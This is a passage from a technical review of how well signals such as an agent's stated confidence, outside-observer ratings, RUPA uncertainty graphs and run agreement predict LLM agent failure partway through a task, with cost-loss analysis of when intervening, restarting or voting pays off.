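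The type of task also matters. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, stated confidence halfway through had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files, so early mistakes have lasting effects, whereas an abandoned web search usually has none. They also found changes of direction in only 50% of runs, compared with 87% on BrowseComp.

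However, only 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam contained a detected change, and early confidence was still a weak signal there. The comparison isn't exact, because the 37% includes short runs that the time-course analysis excludes. But it suggests that the number of changes matters less than whether the agent's earlier actions limit what it can do next.

An outside observer may notice trouble before the agent reports it. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read partial BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and look for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the observer's risk rating had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, with 0.93 against 0.81. This was a small test with one pair of models, but it shows that a partial run can contain more information about the outcome than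 the agent's confidence does.

### Do other studies disagree?

Lin and colleagues' finding that stated confidence doesn't consistently beat the step number looks even more discouraging than Li and colleagues' result. The AUROCs are:

| Task and model | Stated chance of success | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.77 |

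The small difference on HotpotQA could be due to chance. When Lin and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which scored 0.495.

The step number does well in ALFWorld because these AUROCs pool checkpoints from every step, and a checkpoint at step 45 probably belongs to a failed run. Among runs at step 10, the step number is always the same, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. An operator can use it to recognize that a long run is likely to fail, but not to decide which of two runs at step 10 to stop.

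Pooling probably also contributes to Llama's score of 0.29. The model's average stated chance of success was about 60% in the first ten steps. It must have been at least 83% in the last ten, because the model overstated its chance by 83 percentage points there. Its confidence rose while the runs still in progress were increasingly likely to fail, which would lower the pooled AUROC even if confidence had some predictive value at each step.

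Li and colleagues instead compared runs at the same fraction of their length. That removes this effect but requires each run's final length, which is unknown while the run is in progress. The two studies therefore measure different things, and neither reports how well stated confidence ranks runs at the same step.

Bouchard and Chauhan's test of resampled next actions, with a best AUROC of 0.588, also doesn't measure early prediction. They resampled actions from points partway through a run, but their score combined agreement over the whole run, so it would be available only at the end.

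Mehta came closer to testing early agreement. He measured how often ten fresh runs of a HotpotQA question took the same actions by step 2, which is nearly halfway through a typical run. This measure predicted whether the most common answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.58 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama 3.1 70B. But runs that take different actions can still reach the same result, as in the jacket example, so the test doesn't show whether the runs were already heading towards different results.

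*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. It introduces RUPA (relational uncertainty propagation for agents), a method that represents a single run as a graph. The nodes are events in the run, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Arrows connect earlier events, such as an error message or a previous attempt at the same action, to the steps they may have influenced.

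Each of the agent's steps starts with a local uncertainty $U_t$, computed from token probabilities. Events in the environment get theirs from signs of trouble, such as failed calls and empty results. RUPA then adds the uncertainty $H_t$ that the step inherits from the past:

$$R_t=\lambda_u U_t+\lambda_h H_t.$$

Both weights default to 1. $H_t$ combines a weighted average over the linked events with a fading average over all earlier steps. Links for repeated actions and error feedback count for more than a link to the previous step, and an old event's influence shrinks by a fifth with each step. A confident action can therefore receive a high risk score if the agent has already tried it and failed.

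On complete runs, RUPA's AUROC averaged between 0.58 and 0.86 for six open-weight models on three benchmarks. This was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the best of five other methods for each model. The researchers also tested shortened runs with one model, MiniMax-M2.7, on GAIA and Terminal-Bench. RUPA again did better than the others, especially when only a small or moderate part of the run was available. The comparison didn't include stated confidence or the step number, so it can't show that RUPA beats either as an early warning.

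These results are more consistent than they first appear. Li and colleagues also found earlier warning signs on Terminal-Bench than in deep research, and their outside observer looked for the same kind of repetition that RUPA weights heavily. Most likely, an agent's behaviour gives earlier warning than its stated confidence, and failure is easier to predict early when actions have lasting effects. None of these studies tested resampling divergence, the signal designed to show what is still undecided at a given step.

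### An experiment with restarts

Testing resampling divergence requires restarting several runs from the same checkpoint, letting them finish, and checking whether the amount they disagree with each other predicts the outcome of the original run.

A reasonable design would use 300 tasks that take about 32 steps each, roughly the average on BrowseComp, in an environment that the analyst can restore exactly:

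1. Make two original runs of each task and grade them. This gives 600 runs.
2. Choose checkpoints at steps 8, 16 and 24, before looking at any signal. Save the agent's transcript and environment at each one.
3. Restart every original run five times from each checkpoint, at the same temperature and with the original step limit. This gives up to 9,000 restarts.
4. Make five fresh runs of each task from the beginning, or 1,500 in all.
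5. At each checkpoint, measure the share of pairs of restarts that reach the same result. Record the original agent's stated confidence, its repeated actions and an outside model's risk rating at the same point.
6. Grade the restarts, but keep these grades out of the divergence score.

Restarts from steps 8, 16 and 24 of a 32-step run need 24, 16 and 8 more steps, which is half a complete run on average. The 9,000 restarts are therefore equivalent to about 4,500 complete runs, bringing the total to the equivalent of about 6,600. This would cost $330 at GraphACM's 5 cents a run, or $13,200 at $2 a run. Some runs will finish before the later checkpoints, which reduces the cost, but those that continue may be longer than average, which would raise it. Li and colleagues' main experiment used almost four times as many runs, with five models each attempting 646 questions eight times.

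Comparing the restarts with fresh runs shows whether the checkpoint adds any information about the outcome. If five restarts from step 16 predict the outcome no better than five runs from the beginning, they are probably measuring only the difficulty of the task. The graded restarts can also be used to estimate how well any signal available at the checkpoint could predict the outcome. If three of five restarts succeed, the original run's chance of success from that point was roughly 60%, and the AUROC of these estimates gives a rough ceiling for such signals. Estimates from five restarts are noisy, so the true ceiling would be somewhat higher.

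If half of the runs succeed and the intraclass correlation is 0.5, an AUROC of around 0.7 would have a 95% margin of about 0.05 at the first checkpoint. The margin would grow at later checkpoints because fewer runs would still be going. About 75 tasks would have one successful and one failed original run. Comparing the two runs within each of these tasks holds difficulty fixed, but the margin would be about 0.11, so this test could confirm only a fairly strong signal. An analyst interested mainly in this comparison should use more original runs and fewer checkpoints.

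The analysis should treat each checkpoint separately, because the meaning of agreement may change during a run. Weather ensembles become less informative at long lead times as their members spread out to cover the normal range of weather. Agent restarts may have the opposite problem late in a run, agreeing because the result is already settled, whether right or wrong. In the coding example, none of the 32 restarts after step 6 succeeded. If they had all produced the same bad fix, their low divergence would have been a poor reason for confidence.

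Divergence at a checkpoint would also have to be worth the compute needed to measure it. Five restarts from half-way use as much compute as two and a half complete runs. With almost the same amount, an operator could do three fresh runs and accept the answer only if they agree, so the signal needs to work better than that simpler rule.

### The cost-loss rule

A useful prediction doesn't have to be very accurate, but it has to lead to better decisions. Forecasters use a simple rule for this. Suppose that gritting a road costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$ if ice forms. If the probability of ice is $p$, gritting saves $pL$ on average, so it is worthwhile when

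$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

$L$ includes only the loss that gritting can prevent. Lin and colleagues describe a closely related rule for classifiers that Chow published in 1970. Under this rule, a classifier declines to answer if its probability of error exceeds the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error.

Suppose a wrong research answer from an agent costs a company $20, and an employee can take over the task for $13 and always gets it right. The employee should take over when the probability of failure is above 13/20, or 65%. Li and colleagues' results show how well the agent's stated confidence would work as a warning. On average, 62% of runs failed. Halfway through, warning when confidence was below 0.8 caught 62% of failures, and 68% of the warnings were correct. At the end, a threshold of 0.9 caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the warnings were correct.

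The table applies these averages to 1,000 runs. The net saving is $20 for each failure caught, minus $13 for each warning.

| Rule | Warnings | Failures caught | False alarms | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-way, confidence below 0.8 | 565 | 384 | 181 | $335 |
| Half-way, confidence below 0.9 | 930 | 595 | 335 | −$190 |
| End, confidence below 0.9 | 535 | 471 | 64 | $2,465 |
| Employee does every task | 1,000 | 620 | 380 | −$600 |
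| Perfect warning | 620 | 620 | 0 | $4,340 |

The best rule applied half-way through a run achieves 8% of the saving from a perfect warning, compared with 57% for the rule applied at the end. Raising the half-way threshold catches nearly all the failures but loses money on false alarms. An early warning also saves the cost of finishing the run, but in this example the second half would have to cost about $3.80 for the 0.8 threshold at half-way to do as well as waiting until the end.

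The rule requires a calibrated probability, and stated confidence usually isn't one. Halfway through Li and colleagues' runs, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Someone who took that confidence at face value would estimate a 23% risk of failure for a typical run and not intervene.

Operators can use graded runs to correct this miscalibration. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA data, a correction based on 25 graded runs improved calibration about three quarters of the time, and one based on 200 improved it almost every time. However, applying the same correction to every step left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged, so an operator who acts on late warnings should correct them separately.

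### When intervening does harm

Interventions in the middle of a run can turn a good answer into a bad one, which the employee in the example never did. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure and used it to interrupt agents. If the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the transcript.

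The predictor was very good, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. But undoing actions reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotpotQA from 64% to 38%. With GLM-4.7, the same intervention made no difference or lowered success slightly. A larger, 14-billion-parameter predictor was no more accurate. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even perfect predictions would have raised success by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

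They explain the results with two rates. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of successful runs that it spoils. If the agent normally fails with probability $p$, the change in its success rate is

$$pr-(1-p)d.$$

The intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate $p$ exceeds $d/(r+d)$, where $r$ is the recovery rate and $d$ is the disruption rate. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant increase in success rate was from 5.8% to 8.6%. For MiniMax-M2.1, disruption was 7.3 times as common as recovery, which puts the threshold at 88%, far above its 36% failure rate on HotpotQA.

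These rates come from comparing separate runs with and without the intervention. Some outcomes would have changed in a second ordinary run, so the estimates of $r$ and $d$ both include changes due to chance. The estimated net effect doesn't have this bias, but a pilot should include repeated runs without the intervention to show how many changes the intervention caused.

The cost-loss rule and the disruption threshold are two cases of one rule. If a failure costs $V$ and the intervention costs $C$, intervening is worthwhile when

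$$V\big[pr-(1-p)d\big]>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C/V+d}{r+d}.$$

If the intervention never spoils a good run, $d$ is 0 and the threshold is $C/(rV)$, which is the cost-loss rule with $rV$ as the avoidable loss. If $C$ is 0 instead, the threshold is $d/(r+d)$.

The rates can also vary from one moment to another, even when the risk of failure is the same. For example, two shop agents might each have a 60% chance of failing. One has edited the wrong module but hasn't submitted anything, so a reminder to place a trial order would probably save the run. The other has already refunded the wrong customers and can't recover the money, so an intervention wouldn't help.

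Lin and colleagues call the relevant quantity *intervention advantage*, which is the expected result of a particular intervention minus the expected result of letting the agent continue. They take the idea from *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). In an ALFWorld experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the predictor's inputs and method the same but trained it to estimate the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure. Regret, the benefit lost through poor decisions, fell from 0.51 to 0.09, but the gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

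It is harder to measure how much an intervention improves the chance of success than to measure the risk of failure, because each run happens either with the intervention or without it. The restart experiment could allow a comparison if, from each checkpoint, an analyst let some restarts continue normally and gave others a warning, a clarifying answer or a different model, then compared their success rates.

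*Learn then Bet* (2026) describes monitors that learn readable rules for intervening during a run while directly controlling the rate of false interventions. This limits how often good runs are interrupted, but an operator still needs to know whether intervening rescues runs that would otherwise fail.

### Restarting after the run

Li and colleagues compared an intervention during the run with one at the end. The first, from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, makes the agent pause and rethink whenever its confidence drops below 0.8. The second, BrowseConf-Neg, lets the agent finish and restarts the task if its final confidence is below 0.9. It tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, and allows up to ten runs.

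With two models on all three benchmarks, restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, and accuracy kept rising with each additional run. This fits the finding that final confidence predicts the outcome much better than confidence halfway through.

However, the comparison changes more than timing. The restarted agent gets a clean start and a hint about which answer to avoid, while the interrupted agent keeps its transcript and only reconsiders. Some of the gain may also come from having several attempts. Restarting randomly chosen runs, with the same number of steps, would show how much choosing runs by confidence contributed. The results support restarting as a practical choice for web research, but they don't show that every intervention during a run is worse than restarting.

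Restarting also suits tasks that leave no lasting effects, such as search, where it only takes more time and computation. Restarting a customer-service agent doesn't undo a booking it has already cancelled, so an early warning could be worth acting on there even if it is less accurate than a later one.

### Choosing the next action

An uncertainty signal can also guide the agent before it acts. Ma, Cao and colleagues sampled several possible actions at each step and carried out the one with the lowest RUPA score. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 10.5% with random choice to 21.3%, and MiniMax-M2.7's from 22.5% to 27.0%. RUPA also did better than the other signals tested this way for all four models on both Terminal-Bench and GAIA.

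Here the signal only has to rank actions at the same step, not predict whether the whole run will fail, so a badly calibrated score can still help. But Qwen3.5-27B solves only about ten more tasks on a benchmark of 89, and sampling several actions at every step adds to the compute each run uses.

### Declining and voting

When an operator can make several complete runs, the simplest ways to use agreement between them are to decline uncertain tasks or to take a majority vote. In Mehta's HotpotQA tests, requiring five runs to agree instead of three raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 88% to 90% and lowered the share of questions answered from 55% to 48%. Mehta also chose agreement thresholds using 70% of the questions and tested them on the rest, with results close to those from requiring unanimity.

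Declining also produces false alarms. GPT-5 declined about 45 of every 100 questions under the three-run rule, but its overall accuracy implies that the majority answer would have been right on about 31 of those 45. The error rate was therefore about 30% on declined questions and 12% on accepted ones.

By the cost-loss rule, declining the questions the three-run rule flags is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about 3.4 times as bad as declining. If it is more than about 8.4 times as bad, declining the accepted questions is worthwhile too. The three-run rule is useful only between those values, before counting the cost of the extra runs. For Gemini 3 Pro, whose error rate was about 30% on declined questions and 27% on accepted ones, the useful range is about 3.4 to 3.8.

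Majority voting helped less. Mehta compared the accuracy of one run with the most common answer from three or ten.

| Model | One run | Majority of three | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% |

Earlier work found that voting produced gains of 5 to 17 percentage points on questions answered without tools. Mehta attributes the smaller gains here to shared errors, since a vote can't correct a mistake that most runs make. Llama gained the most, and only 25% of its errors were on questions where its runs behaved consistently, compared with 61% for Claude. Voting is therefore most useful for an agent whose runs fail in different ways.
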